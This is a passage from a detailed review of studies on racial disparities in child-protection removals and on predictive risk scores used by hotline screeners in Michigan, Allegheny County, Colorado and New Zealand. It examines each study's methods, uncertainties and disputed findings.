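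Their other check is more convincing. They dropped both the assumption and the reliance on the rota, and calculated bounds on the investigators' gap from statewide rates. The gap was still between 0.9 and 1.5 points. It would disappear only if contact with investigators lowered Black children's potential by about five points and raised white children's by about five.

Most studies that compare officials also assume that they rank cases alike, so that a strict official removes every child a lenient one would, plus others. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) discusses why this assumption fails when officials differ in skill as well as strictness. The Michigan method doesn't require it, but does require a regular relation, as removals approach zero, between how many children officials remove and how many of the rest the agency investigates again. The relation would bend if, for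 instance, the investigators who removed almost nobody were also the worst at recognising danger.

A bend would have little effect on the size of the overall gap. Using only investigators who removed 1% of children or fewer, and assuming nothing about the removed children, the researchers put the investigators' gap between 1.6 and 1.7 points. A bend would have much more effect on which children the gap affects. Suppose the true figure for group A in the invented example were 16% instead of 17%. Then 16 of its 40 removed children would have had potential, and the removal rates would be 10% for children with potential and 2.9% for those without. The overall gap between the groups would still be about 1 point, but nearly all of it would fall on children who would have been safe at home.

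The published standard error is 0.2 for the investigators' average gap of 1.7 points and 2.3 for their gap of 5.8 points among high-risk children. Straight and curved lines gave very similar estimates of μ, which supports the finding that the gap is larger among high-risk children, but that finding is much less certain than the existence of a gap.

### Are white children under-protected?

Among children with the potential for later maltreatment at home, calls about Black children ended in removal 8.5% of the time, compared with 4.5% for white children. Baron and colleagues suggest that the agency may be failing to protect white children in high-risk homes. They cite earlier research in Michigan, some of it their own, which found that foster care reduced later maltreatment and criminal convictions and improved schooling for children whose removal depended on which investigator they got. They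 calculate that lowering the removal rate for Black children to the rate for white children could widen the gap in adult convictions between Black and white people by 10%.

This reading holds only if removal is good for the children, which an estimate of disparity can't establish. If many of these families would have done as well with help at home, the same figures show Black families losing children in circumstances where white families keep theirs. Baron and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of foster care may vary from place to place, and that their calculation leaves out the value parents place on keeping their children.

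The definition of "high-risk" is also a problem because it refers to a new investigation within six months. About 75% of the investigations in the sample ended without enough evidence to confirm the allegation, so many children with "potential for future maltreatment" may be children who would be reported again without an investigator finding anything. The researchers found similar gaps when they used a confirmed allegation or a later removal as the outcome. This eases the concern, but the agency decides those outcomes too.

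The outcome also depends on who gets reported. Baron and colleagues cite evidence that doctors are more likely to report Black children than white children with comparable injuries. If so, new investigations overstate the risk to Black children, and the true overall gap is larger than the estimate, which is why they consider the estimate cautious. But the same bias would weaken the under-protection reading, because some of the "high-risk" Black children whom investigators removed would have been in less danger than the white children they are compared with. The gaps were similar for calls from professionals who must report suspected abuse and calls from others, but that check can't detect a bias common to both groups.

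Investigators' own race may also affect the racial gap in removals. White investigators removed high-risk Black children at a rate 8.4 percentage points higher than high-risk white children, while Black investigators removed them at a rate 5.7 points lower. Because 86% of investigators were white, high-risk Black children were removed at a higher rate on average. The evidence that investigators' race matters is weak, though. When the researchers accounted for investigators' sex, experience, county and caseload together, the difference between Black and white investigators shrank from 14.1 to 8.4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

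None of these gaps includes what happens before someone calls the hotline. In *The Push for Racial Equity in Child Welfare*, Baron, Goldstein and Ryan (2023) examined "blind removals", a reform that hides a child's race from the officials who decide on removal. They found that Black children are over-represented in most foster care systems mainly because agencies are much more likely to investigate them. A reform confined to the removal decision could eliminate the investigators' gap and still leave most of the over-representation in place.

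### National bounds

To see whether Michigan is unusual, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement*, analysed 23 million investigations in 45 states. The national data don't identify investigators, so the researchers couldn't extrapolate and calculated bounds instead. For one bound, they assumed that every removed child would have been investigated again if left at home, and for the other, that removed children would have been investigated again at the same rate as the children who stayed.

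The gap in removals after an investigation lay between 0.17 and 1.66 points. The researchers summarise it as 1.22 points, 42% more than a conventional regression gives. This figure is a plain average over all the combinations the bounds allow, so it treats every combination as equally likely. Their estimates of 3.6 points for children with potential and 0.69 for those without are averages of the same kind. These averages agree with Michigan's pattern, but they are much less firm than the finding that the national gap is above zero.

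The gap was positive in 37 states and negative in eight, including Florida, Alabama and Missouri. It fell by 60% between 2008 and 2020, almost entirely because the removal rate for investigated Black children fell from 7.4% to 6.2% while the rate for white children barely changed. Baron and colleagues warn that the fall may have left some Black children less safe. The data can't show whether it did, because that depends on how removal affects a child.

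National figures could also show a racial gap without any office treating families differently by race, if Black families were more likely to live in places where agencies remove many children of every race. Comparing officials within one Michigan rota avoids this problem.

### Recommendations that inherit earlier decisions

The same data can show how an algorithm would perform if it made the removal recommendation. In *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (2024), Baron, Doyle and colleagues trained separate models for Black and white children to predict whether a child would be investigated again, using the allegation, the child's age, sex and county, and the family's history with the agency. The training data included only children left at home, so the labels were selective. The researchers again extrapolated across investigators to measure the gap in the resulting recommendations.

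The thresholds were set so that the algorithm would remove as many children of each race as investigators had. This put them at a predicted risk of 24.2% for Black children and 29.9% for white children. Among children with potential for future maltreatment, the racial gap in removal rates was about 4 percentage points under the algorithm, compared with 5.8 under investigators.

| Threshold for white children | Result among children with potential |
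|---|---|
| 29.9% | Algorithm removes Black children at a rate about 4 points higher |
| 28.6% | Equal removal rates among investigated children |
| 28.0% | Equal removal rates among all children reported to the hotline |

The last two rows differ because screeners had already investigated a smaller share of the high-risk white children. To offset this, the algorithm has to recommend removal for 7.5% of investigated high-risk white children and 7% of investigated high-risk Black children. Multiplying each rate by the share of high-risk children whom screeners investigated gives about 4.5% of the high-risk children reported in each group. An algorithm that looks fair when tested on investigated families can therefore preserve a disparity that arose in hotline screening.

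The algorithm's racial gap was narrower partly because it found fewer high-risk children of either race, a point the paper doesn't discuss at length. At the same overall removal rate, the algorithm recommended removal for about 7% of high-risk Black children, compared with the researchers' earlier estimate of 13.4% for human investigators. For high-risk white children, the rates were about 3% and 7.6%. Investigators, who had visited the homes, identified roughly twice as many of the children whom the agency would otherwise have investigated again.

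The paper also compared the agency's racial codes with what families had told the state's schools. Investigators had coded roughly one in ten of the children listed as Black or white in school records differently, mostly as multiracial or "other". Studies that compare only children the agency coded as Black or white leave them out. Including them raised the investigators' gap among children with potential from 6.2 to 8.3 points, so relying on the agency's codes left out about a quarter of the gap. Both figures have standard errors of nearly 4 points.

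Baron and colleagues do not conclude whether lowering the threshold for white children would do good overall. No agency can lower it only for children who would otherwise be maltreated, so lowering it would also remove some white children from homes where they would have been safe.

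## Hospital records and a randomised trial

Michigan measured later danger by new investigations, which depend on someone calling the hotline again and on how the agency responds. Hospital injury records depend on neither. Hospital staff log a broken arm whether or not a caseworker has ever visited the child's home, so researchers can count injuries in the families that screeners passed over as well as in those the agency investigated. This solves much of the selective labels problem. The other two faults remain, because an investigation can prevent an injury and because children get hurt for many reasons besides maltreatment.

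### Injuries and the Allegheny score

The Allegheny tool's developers used hospital records to check whether a score trained on removal also tracked harm. They matched the county's referrals to records from Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most of the county's children use. The matching was probabilistic (two records counted as the same child when enough details agreed), so they probably missed some injured children.

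*Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, *JAMA Pediatrics*, 2020) covered 47,305 children reported to the county between April 2010 and May 2016. It counted emergency visits and hospital stays between 2002 and 2015, and compared the children with the highest 5% of scores with those in the bottom half.

| Hospital encounters per 1,000 | Top 5% of scores | Bottom 50% of scores |
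|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

These gaps make it hard to argue that the score captures only the agency's habits, since caseworkers and judges don't write hospital records. They are weaker evidence that the score detects maltreatment, because poor families have more contact with public agencies, which can raise their scores, and their children may also have more accidents.

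The hospital records begin eight years before the first referral in the study. If a doctor treats an injury and calls the hotline, that call becomes part of the child's history and can raise the score on the next referral. An analysis that included such injuries would partly test the score against events that came before it. In their 2019 report on version 2 of the tool, published by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the developers therefore also counted only encounters that came after a referral. The table gives the odds of an encounter after a high-risk referral, divided by the odds after any other referral.

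| Encounter after the referral | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The ratios are much smaller than the gaps in the JAMA Pediatrics study, partly because they compare high-risk referrals with all the others instead of comparing two extremes.

Cancer is a placebo outcome because maltreatment doesn't cause it. A link between cancer and the score would suggest that high-scoring children turn up more often in this hospital's records. The JAMA Pediatrics study found no link, and the 2019 report found no strong link for all children together. But for non-Black children, the report's cancer ratio was 1.68 (confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43), as large as their ratio for abuse injuries. Some of the score's apparent success with non-Black children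 may therefore come from which families use the hospital, or from how well their records match. Cancer showed no such link among Black children, so their smaller ratios may be more trustworthy.

In a summary of the JAMA Pediatrics study, Vaithianathan and colleagues conclude that the score is particularly sensitive to the risk facing white children, and that the agency may be under-protecting them. This would fit one reading of the Michigan results. But contact with courts and agencies may also raise Black children's scores without a matching rise in injuries, in which case the tool flags too many of them. The ratios fit both explanations, and choosing between them would require injury rates for each race at each score.

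Doctors could also distort the comparison by attributing injuries to abuse more readily when a child is Black. They would then record more abuse among low-scoring Black children too, which would shrink the ratio. The figures for any injury are less affected, because a fracture counts whatever the doctor suspects.

The racial make-up of the cohort is unclear. According to the study's abstract, 59.6% of the children were Black, but Black children account for 44% of the records in the 2019 report, which cover most of the same years. The abstract's two percentages may be swapped.

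### Children the agency never visited

The study's main contribution to the selective labels problem is that its cohort included children whose referrals screeners had closed without investigation. Hospital records, unlike removal records, can test whether a score built from investigated families also ranks uninvestigated ones correctly. However, the headline rates combine both groups, so a score that worked well for investigated children and poorly for uninvestigated children could still produce the same rates.

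Deaths and critical injuries offer a small further check. According to their report for the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the developers of version 1 could calculate a removal score for 18 referrals that came more than 50 days before a death or critical injury. Nine of them scored 15 or more. About 30% of child records score that high, so chance would have produced five or six. The difference is in the direction expected if the score tracks serious harm, but it amounts to only three or four children.

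Investigations also affect hospital records. A visit that prevents an injury makes the score look less accurate than it is. A visit that leads to a medical examination can reveal an old injury, which makes the score look more accurate than it is.

Injury records are an imperfect measure of maltreatment because most injuries have other causes and much maltreatment leaves no injury. Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert (2012), in *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury*, examined 260,294 admissions of children under five to English hospitals with a fracture or a head or neck injury. Hospital codes linked only 3.2% of them to maltreatment. *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants Prior to Child Abuse*, a study of infants with US public health insurance, found that 70% of the children whom doctors diagnosed as maltreated had no documented injury beforehand. A child who goes hungry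 or unsupervised may never appear in injury data, so a hospital check can support a score's ranking of physical danger while leaving its ranking of neglect almost untested. Insurance claims don't fill this gap. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* concludes that models built only on such claims identify abuse and neglect with low to moderate accuracy.

### A trial in Colorado

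The hospital studies tested a score, while *Better Together?*, by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, used hospital records to test whether children fare better when staff can see one. The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 in one of Colorado's largest counties, where teams of about six social workers met each weekday morning to decide which calls to investigate.

The researchers randomised access to the score by household. By design, the team could look up each child's score, from 1 to 20, for half of the households. For the others, the screen showed no score and the team worked as usual. Households kept their status if someone reported them again. Like the Allegheny tool, the model predicted removal within two years, but it did not take the current allegation into account. The analysis covers 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Grimon and Mills did not build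 the tool, but the developers' research centre carried out the randomisation, and two of the developers led the wider programme that included the trial.

In the February 2026 version, children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries. The January 2025 version reported 29% fewer.

| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the main hospital analysis | 3,431 | 4,681 |
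| Fall in injury visits per child | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Fall in per cent | 29% | 21% |
| p-value | Below 0.05 | 0.068 |

The change appears to come mainly from the sample. The earlier version left out children who entered the trial after its first year, a restriction Grimon and Mills had not planned in advance. There was a case for it, because the county made the score available for every family once the trial finished in March and the hospital data ended in June 2022, so the score had only a few months to make a difference for children who entered late. The later version includes everyone, which makes its lower figure safer. That figure is still imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval running from almost no effect to a fall of roughly 40%.

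The trial's main outcome was an index of harm that combined six kinds of hospital visit, including visits for injuries, urgent visits and visits with a maltreatment code. It left out the first 30 days after the referral, when an investigation might lead to a doctor's visit. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, an online register of economic experiments, the researchers listed their hospital outcomes before they received the data but had not decided how to combine them. Other ways of combining them gave p-values between about 0.05 and 0.10.

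Errors in the randomisation add some doubt. Software overwrote the status of 238 children, and the researchers dropped them. The attempted repair made larger sibling groups with no recorded mother more likely to have a visible score. Three such siblings had a one-in-eight chance of being placed in the control group instead of one in two. The analysis adjusts for this. Another 80 children moved from the control group to the visible-score group during the trial. If none of them had suffered harm, the fall in injuries would be smaller and no longer close to significant (p = 0.125).

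The agency's records show no clear effect on re-referrals or removals, so an evaluator with only those records would have missed the fall in injuries. Either the hospital data picked up harm that the agency's outcomes miss, or the fall was partly luck. A placebo test on cancer visits showed no effect, but these visits were so rare that the trial had only a 9% chance of detecting an effect.

### Black children's contact with the agency

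Among children with below-average scores, teams without access to the score investigated about 27% of non-Black children and about 69% of Black children. With access, the rates were about 30% and 32%. Among higher-scoring children, access made almost no difference to the racial gap.

This is a striking change, but the trial included only 170 Black children. If half of them scored below the median, the result comes from about 40 in each arm. Over all scores, the gap narrowed by 13 points with a standard error of 11, which chance could explain. The agency had no race on file for 29% of children, and the low-score result weakens when the researchers add race from hospital records. It is also not statistically significant in their preregistered analysis, which treats the score as a number from 1 to 20. The trial found no rise in harm among Black children, though with so few of them it could have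 missed one.

### What the teams did with the score

The teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the decisions for which they had it, but they did not follow it mechanically. They investigated about 30% of children whether or not they could see the score, and seeing it did not lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often.

Teams with the score seem to have chosen differently within each level of risk. Randomisation gave both groups the same mix of danger at the start, so less harm after one group's closed calls would mean its teams had closed safer ones. The harm index among closed calls was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the score, which was on the edge of statistical significance. Among the children investigated, caseworkers found injuries on about 11% with the score and 6% without it.

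The teams' notes suggest why. When they had the score, they more often mentioned siblings and custody, and more often compared the new allegation with the family's past. Grimon and Mills argue that a summary of the family's history left the teams freer to think about what the caller had said. They can't rule out that showing any number would have had a similar effect, by reminding teams to look at the history. But when a team tried to open a score and the tool failed to return one, the children did no better than those in the control group.

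The benefits may not transfer to a hotline that works differently. These teams discussed each call for about 20 minutes on average, decided unanimously, and had no rule requiring them to investigate high scorers.

### Workers against the algorithm alone

Grimon and Mills also asked how children would have fared if the algorithm had decided alone. They could not test this directly, because state law requires some investigations and rules out others, whatever the score. Instead, they imagined that the county had investigated the 30% of control-group children with the highest scores. Comparing these imagined decisions with the county's actual ones gives four kinds of case.

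| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would close |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Outcome on record | Missing: assume no extra harm if closed |
| Team closed | Missing: try a range of benefits from a visit | Outcome on record |

Hospital records exist for all four groups, but in two of them they show what happened after a decision the algorithm would not have made. If a call was closed but the algorithm would have investigated it, the researchers subtract an assumed benefit, R, from the child's recorded harm, without going below the level of a child with no hospital visits. If a call was investigated but the algorithm would have closed it, they leave the recorded harm unchanged.

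Both steps favour the algorithm, because they treat its extra visits as helping children and the visits it drops as harmless. Its estimated results must therefore be better than those of the teams without the score. Even so, teams with the score did slightly better than this estimate unless R exceeded one standard deviation. By comparison, children in foster care differed from other children by about half a standard deviation. The difference between the teams with the score and the algorithm was well within what chance could produce, so the trial gives a county little reason to automate the decision, but it does not prove that automation would be worse.

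The comparison of investigation rates is more reliable because it does not depend on missing outcomes. At the same overall investigation rate, following the algorithm would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did.

A milder policy would let teams decide but require them to investigate the highest scorers. When teams did not see the score, children who scored 20 and whose calls the teams closed later suffered harm about 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams saw the score, the figure was about 0.1, so compulsory visits would have had less harm to prevent. That drop has a p-value of 0.07 and is based on few children.

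### Access to a score is not an investigation

The trial randomised what the teams could see, but the teams still chose whom to investigate. It therefore measures the tool's effect on children and does not supply the missing labels. For the 70% of children whose calls the teams closed, nobody knows whether a visit would have ended in removal. The Michigan rota can partly stand in for random investigation, but random access to the tool cannot, because that access did not change how often teams investigated.

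An agency that wanted the labels themselves would have to choose some visits at random, for example by investigating a sample of the calls that staff would normally close. If it visited 400 such families and 20 of the visits ended in removal, it would estimate the removal rate among closed calls at about 5%, give or take two points. The other 380 families would have gone through investigations that staff had seen no need for and that did not end in removal. Random investigations may also be unlawful. In Colorado, agencies need evidence other than the score before they investigate.

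To learn what happens when nobody visits, an agency would have to close a random sample of the calls that staff want to investigate. Some of the children in those calls would be in danger, and staff would already suspect it. The agency might be able to justify deciding at random on calls where staff are undecided, but the labels would then describe only those calls.

### New Zealand's halted study

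In 2015 New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development planned to test a predictive model by scoring about 60,000 children born that year, taking no action on the scores, and checking two years later which children had suffered abuse. The minister, Anne Tolley, stopped the plan and wrote on the proposal that the children were "not lab rats", the news site Stuff reported that July.

The ministry had a scientific reason for not acting on the scores. If social workers had helped the high-scoring families and the help had worked, the predictions would have looked wrong. Defenders of such a design can add that the children would have been no worse off than if nobody had calculated a score, since existing services would have continued. The objection is that the ministry would know more once it had the scores. It would have a list of babies it had particular reason to worry about, and it would be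 waiting to see which of them came to harm. This objection is stronger the better the model is, because the ministry would be withholding help from the children most likely to need it.

Researchers can avoid the dilemma by scoring children whose early years are already over, so that no official holds a warning while there is still time to use it. In *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment*, Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein built a model on New Zealand children born in 2010 and applied it to those born in 2011, flagging the top 10% as very high risk. According to the American Academy of Pediatrics (2018), the model identified at birth the children most likely to be in hospital or to die by the age of three. The children's outcomes reflect any help they received, so the study can't show what would have happened without it.

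The Colorado trial falls somewhere between the two. The system also scored control families, but the teams could not see those scores, so some children with the highest scores went without a visit and came to harm. However, the teams reviewed all those calls and could look up nearly all the information behind the scores. It was also uncertain whether seeing the score would help, though that defence weakens as evidence for a tool accumulates. The ethics review that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services commissioned for its own tool held that failing to use the most accurate measure available would raise ethical issues. A county that accepts this has a reason to adopt a score and not to withhold it from a control group.

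## What changed in Allegheny when screeners saw the score

Allegheny County turned the score on for every screener in August 2016, so unlike the trial in *Better Together?*, it has no comparison group of screeners working without the score. Researchers have instead compared decisions made before and after that month. The agency did not investigate the families whose referrals screeners closed, so researchers need some other sign of whether closing those referrals was right. They also can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the hotline around the same time.

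### Judging a closed referral by the next call

Two Stanford researchers did the first evaluation under contract. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. They left out the four months in between because the tool at first gave no score unless a child on the call already had a county record, so a newborn whose parents had a long history with the agency could go unscored.

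An investigation counted as accurate if the agency then took further action, such as opening a case, or if it took none but someone reported the child again within two months. A closed referral counted as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months.

A new call therefore counts in favour of investigating and against closing. Suppose an angry ex-partner rings the hotline every month with the same unfounded complaint. After next month's call, an investigation counts as accurate even if the caseworker found nothing, while a closure counts as inaccurate. If the screener closes a referral about a child in danger and nobody reports the child again, the closure counts as accurate.

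| | Before the tool | After |
|---|---|---|
| Children whose referrals screeners investigated | 48.2% | 46.2% |
| Accurate investigations, all children | 42.9% | 46.6% |
| Accurate investigations, white children | 39.3% | 46.4% |
| Accurate investigations, Black children | 47.3% | 47.5% |
| Accurate closures, all children | 85.0% | 84.3% |
| Accurate closures, white children | 84.1% | 83.8% |
| Accurate closures, Black children | 84.4% | 83.0% |

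The accuracy of investigations rose for white children and hardly changed for Black children. Closures became slightly less accurate, though the drop for all children combined could be due to chance. After adjusting for changes in the mix of families, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince estimated that about 24 more children a month were accurately investigated, almost all of them white. They also estimated about 11 more inaccurate closures a month, but this increase was not statistically significant.

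In a month-by-month analysis, the share of accurate investigations rose by ten percentage points when the tool was introduced, then fell by about half a point a month.

The racial difference is hard to interpret. Before the tool, investigations of Black children led to further action or a new call more often than investigations of white children. Screeners may have waited for stronger evidence before investigating Black families, or investigators may have acted more readily once they arrived. The measure can't separate these explanations, because the agency decides whether to take further action. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also note that, since nobody knows the true rate of maltreatment in each group, a change in one group's figures could mean that a disparity had widened or narrowed.

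The hotline changed in other ways when the tool arrived. Staff had previously made a short home visit, called a field screen, before closing a referral on any family with a child under seven. The new rule lowered the age to four but added home-schooled children and families with four or more referrals in two years and no investigation. Screeners, who had mainly gathered information for a supervisor, also began recommending a decision. The accuracy of closures fell most for children aged four to six, who no longer received an automatic visit, so some of that decline may be unrelated to the score. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince attribute their results to the tool together with these policies.

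The county had also hoped that a shared score would make screeners' decisions more consistent with one another. The evaluation found no significant change in consistency among the 11 screeners who handled at least 350 referrals in both periods, but that was too few screeners to detect a modest change.

### The racial gap in investigations

The most detailed study of the tool's effect on racial disparities is *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). It used 79,725 referrals on which screeners had a choice, mostly for neglect and made between January 2010 and September 2019. It classed a referral as Black if any child on it was Black, and as white if at least one child was white and none was Black.

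Two of the three authors have a stake in the result. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county, still work with the county on other projects, and have interests in a data analytics company. They disclose all of this in the paper.

The method, known as difference-in-differences, compares two changes:

(Black rate after − Black rate before) − (white rate after − white rate before)

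If both rates would have moved in parallel without the tool, the result is the tool's effect on the gap between them. It does not show whether the tool raised or lowered investigations overall.

| Gap between Black and white referrals | Before the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 10.9 points | −3.3 |
| Investigated, same score and similar circumstances | 6.4 points | −3.1 |
| Investigated, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 points | −6.0 |
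| Child removed within three months | 3.7 points | −1.9 |
| Child removed, measured against automatically investigated referrals | 3.5 points | −1.7 |

The effect was largest among the highest scores. Referrals in this range are usually investigated by default, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close one. The screener sees a notice that the high-risk protocol applies, but not the score itself. Investigations of high-scoring families rose overall, and the racial gap in those investigations shrank by about two-thirds.

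The year-by-year results make the default look even more important. For all referrals together, the gap dropped sharply in the year the tool arrived and then widened again, but among the highest scores the reduction lasted. The 3.3-point figure is an average over three years, so it may overstate the lasting effect on ordinary referrals.

Rittenhouse and colleagues warn that a tool without a default might have different effects, and evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a county in the western United States whose software could show the score in morning screening meetings but not in the afternoon. Having the score led teams to investigate slightly fewer low-risk referrals, but the effect faded over time and did not extend to higher-risk ones. In Northampton County, *Predictive Risk Scores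 in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) randomised 4,752 referrals and found that giving supervisors a score alongside the case records increased services and foster care placements for the children at highest predicted risk. It found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

### Was it the tool?

The two Allegheny studies reach different conclusions about whether the racial gap in investigations was already closing before the tool was introduced in August 2016. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that the share of children investigated had been falling since early 2015, faster for Black children than for white children, and that the fall largely stopped when the tool was introduced, most noticeably for Black children. If that is right, the gap was already closing and the tool may have slowed its closing. Rittenhouse and colleagues looked for a trend in the gap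 before the tool and found no consistent one. Their quarterly estimates are noisy, but their reading seems safer because their data go back to 2010, whereas Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's baseline covers only 19 months.

They also disagree about what else changed. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, no other change to screening coincided with the tool. The 2019 evaluation describes two such changes, the new rule on field screens and the larger role for screeners. The 2026 study adjusts for children's ages, which should account for some of the effect of the field-screen rule, but it can't adjust for how screeners and supervisors divided their work.

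Rittenhouse and colleagues also checked whether some other policy could explain the narrower racial gap in removals. The county must investigate every referral that alleges abuse, so the tool could not have changed which of those families the agency visited. If another policy had been reducing the removal of Black children across the county, the racial gap should have narrowed among these referrals too, but it barely changed. Subtracting that small change from the change among neglect referrals left a narrowing of 1.7 points.

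That estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% interval runs from a narrowing of about 3.5 points to no change. The county had deleted its records of abuse referrals from before 2015, which left little more than a year and a half of data from before the tool. The check also can't rule out the other hotline changes as an explanation, because field screens and screeners' recommendations applied only to referrals that screeners could close.

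Rittenhouse and colleagues' simplest regression suggests that the removal gap narrowed mostly because the agency removed fewer Black children, rather than more white ones, but they don't settle the question. Before any adjustment, the share of neglect referrals that ended in removal within three months fell by about 1.4 percentage points for Black referrals and rose by about half a point for white ones. Fewer removals of Black children could mean that the agency spared families unnecessary separations or that it missed children in danger.

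### Which closed referrals count as mistakes

Rittenhouse and colleagues counted two kinds of screener error. A false negative is a referral that the screener closed, but a child on it entered foster care within six months. A false positive is a referral that the screener sent for investigation, but no child on it entered foster care in that time. They also use a second definition of a false positive, which is an investigated referral where investigators confirmed no allegation.

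| Per 1,000 referrals | Before the tool | After |
|---|---|---|
| White, closed and then removed | 15.0 | 11.7 |
| Black, closed and then removed | 30.2 | 27.0 |
| White, investigated without removal | 370 | 356 |
| Black, investigated without removal | 428 | 412 |

Both kinds of error fell for Black and white children, and Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the tool narrowed disparities while improving decisions for both groups. They stress that false negatives fell by 22% for white referrals and 11% for Black ones, and interpret this as a sign that the tool added more high-risk white families to the investigated group. But the absolute falls were almost identical, at 3.3 per 1,000 for white referrals and 3.2 for Black ones. The percentages differ because the Black rate started twice as high. The evidence of a fall for Black referrals is also weaker than it appears in the paper, which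 uses a one-sided test. Its p-value of 0.047 would be about 0.09 in the usual two-sided test.

Counting false negatives this way gets around the missing investigation result for only some of the children. A closed referral normally counts as a false negative only if somebody calls again, the agency investigates the new call, a caseworker seeks removal and a judge agrees, all within six months. If a child stays in danger but nobody calls again, closing the referral counts as a correct decision.

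The tool also influences whether screeners investigate the second call, because it scores that call too. Suppose screeners close referrals on 100 endangered children, somebody calls again about 50 of them, and every investigation of these children ends in removal. If screeners investigate 60% of the second calls, the study counts 30 false negatives. If the score leads them to investigate only 40%, the count falls to 20, but no child is safer. If the score leads them to investigate 80%, the count rises to 40, even though the agency has found more of the children.

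Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the fall in false negatives came from the high-scoring referrals. The default makes a second investigation more likely for these referrals, and the resulting bias would tend to hide an improvement, so the finding is fairly robust for removals. But it is close to what the default was bound to produce, because the score predicts removal, the rule moves high-scoring families from the closed group to the investigated group, and the study defines an error by removal. Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition assumes the agency removes only children who were truly maltreated, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often that assumption fails.

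The count of false positives has the opposite problem, because a visit counts as an error if the caseworker arranges treatment for a parent and so makes removal unnecessary. Among families with the highest scores, investigations without a removal became more common after the county adopted the tool, while investigations without a confirmed allegation became less common. Whether the default imposed needless visits on those families or brought them help therefore depends on which of these two outcomes defines a false positive.

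The study also estimated unwarranted disparity, as the Michigan study did. Because Allegheny does not assign screeners at random, the study could only bound the disparity, at about 9 to 10 points before the tool and about 6 to 7 after. Rittenhouse and colleagues defined the potential for future maltreatment by removal within six months, so these bounds have the same weakness.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

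For some time after August 2016, a software fault created an unplanned test of how closely screeners followed the tool. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool calculated some scores as if part of a family's history did not exist. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off, usually too low. Screeners could still look up the correct history in the county's records.

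The 2020 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the score that screeners saw with the score they should have seen. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators later accepted for services more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Screeners also sometimes overrode the tool's default, investigating 66% of the referrals it flagged for mandatory investigation and 57% of those it flagged by mistake.

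Screeners did not follow the score blindly, but it is less clear that they noticed its errors. A fuller 2022 analysis, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the facts of the case partly predicted the size of the error, so the errors were not random. Families with understated scores may have had problems that were obvious from the call. Only 41 referrals were mistakenly flagged, and the 2022 analysis found some sign that these flags pushed screeners towards investigating, but there were too few cases to be sure.

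Selective labels also limit the test. The outcomes confirm that screeners were often right to investigate despite a low score. But the agency can accept a family for services only after an investigation, so there are no such outcomes for families with wrongly low scores whose referrals screeners closed.

The same 2022 analysis reached a different conclusion about race from the 2026 study. Screeners investigated 68% of referrals involving Black children before the tool and 62% after it, while the rate for all other referrals fell from 59% to 53%, so the gap stayed at nine points. The 2022 analysis has a shorter follow-up, ending in December 2017, but this is unlikely to explain the disagreement because Rittenhouse and colleagues found the gap narrowest soon after the tool arrived. The two studies evidently count different referrals, since the investigation rates in the 2022 analysis are well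 above the 44% in the 2026 study. The 2022 estimates are also imprecise enough to allow for a narrowing of three points, and they suggest some narrowing among referrals that the tool should have flagged. The 2026 study is larger and deserves more weight, but together the two make a modest reduction in the gap more plausible than a large one.

### The score without the screeners

In the 2022 analysis of the fault, researchers also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated only the highest-scoring referrals, keeping the total number of investigations the same. It would have investigated 66% of referrals involving Black children and 51% of the others, a gap of 15 percentage points. Screeners who saw the scores and made the decisions themselves produced a gap of nine points.

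Cheng and colleagues (2022) made the same kind of comparison in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* and concluded that workers do reduce those disparities. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never designed the tool to run without people.

The objection is a good one if the question is whether the county should have adopted the tool. The alternative in 2016 was screeners working without a score, and screeners who had one produced a similar or somewhat smaller gap. But the comparison with the score alone still matters to a county deciding how firm to make its defaults, because if supervisors stopped approving exceptions, decisions on the highest scores would move towards what the score alone would produce.

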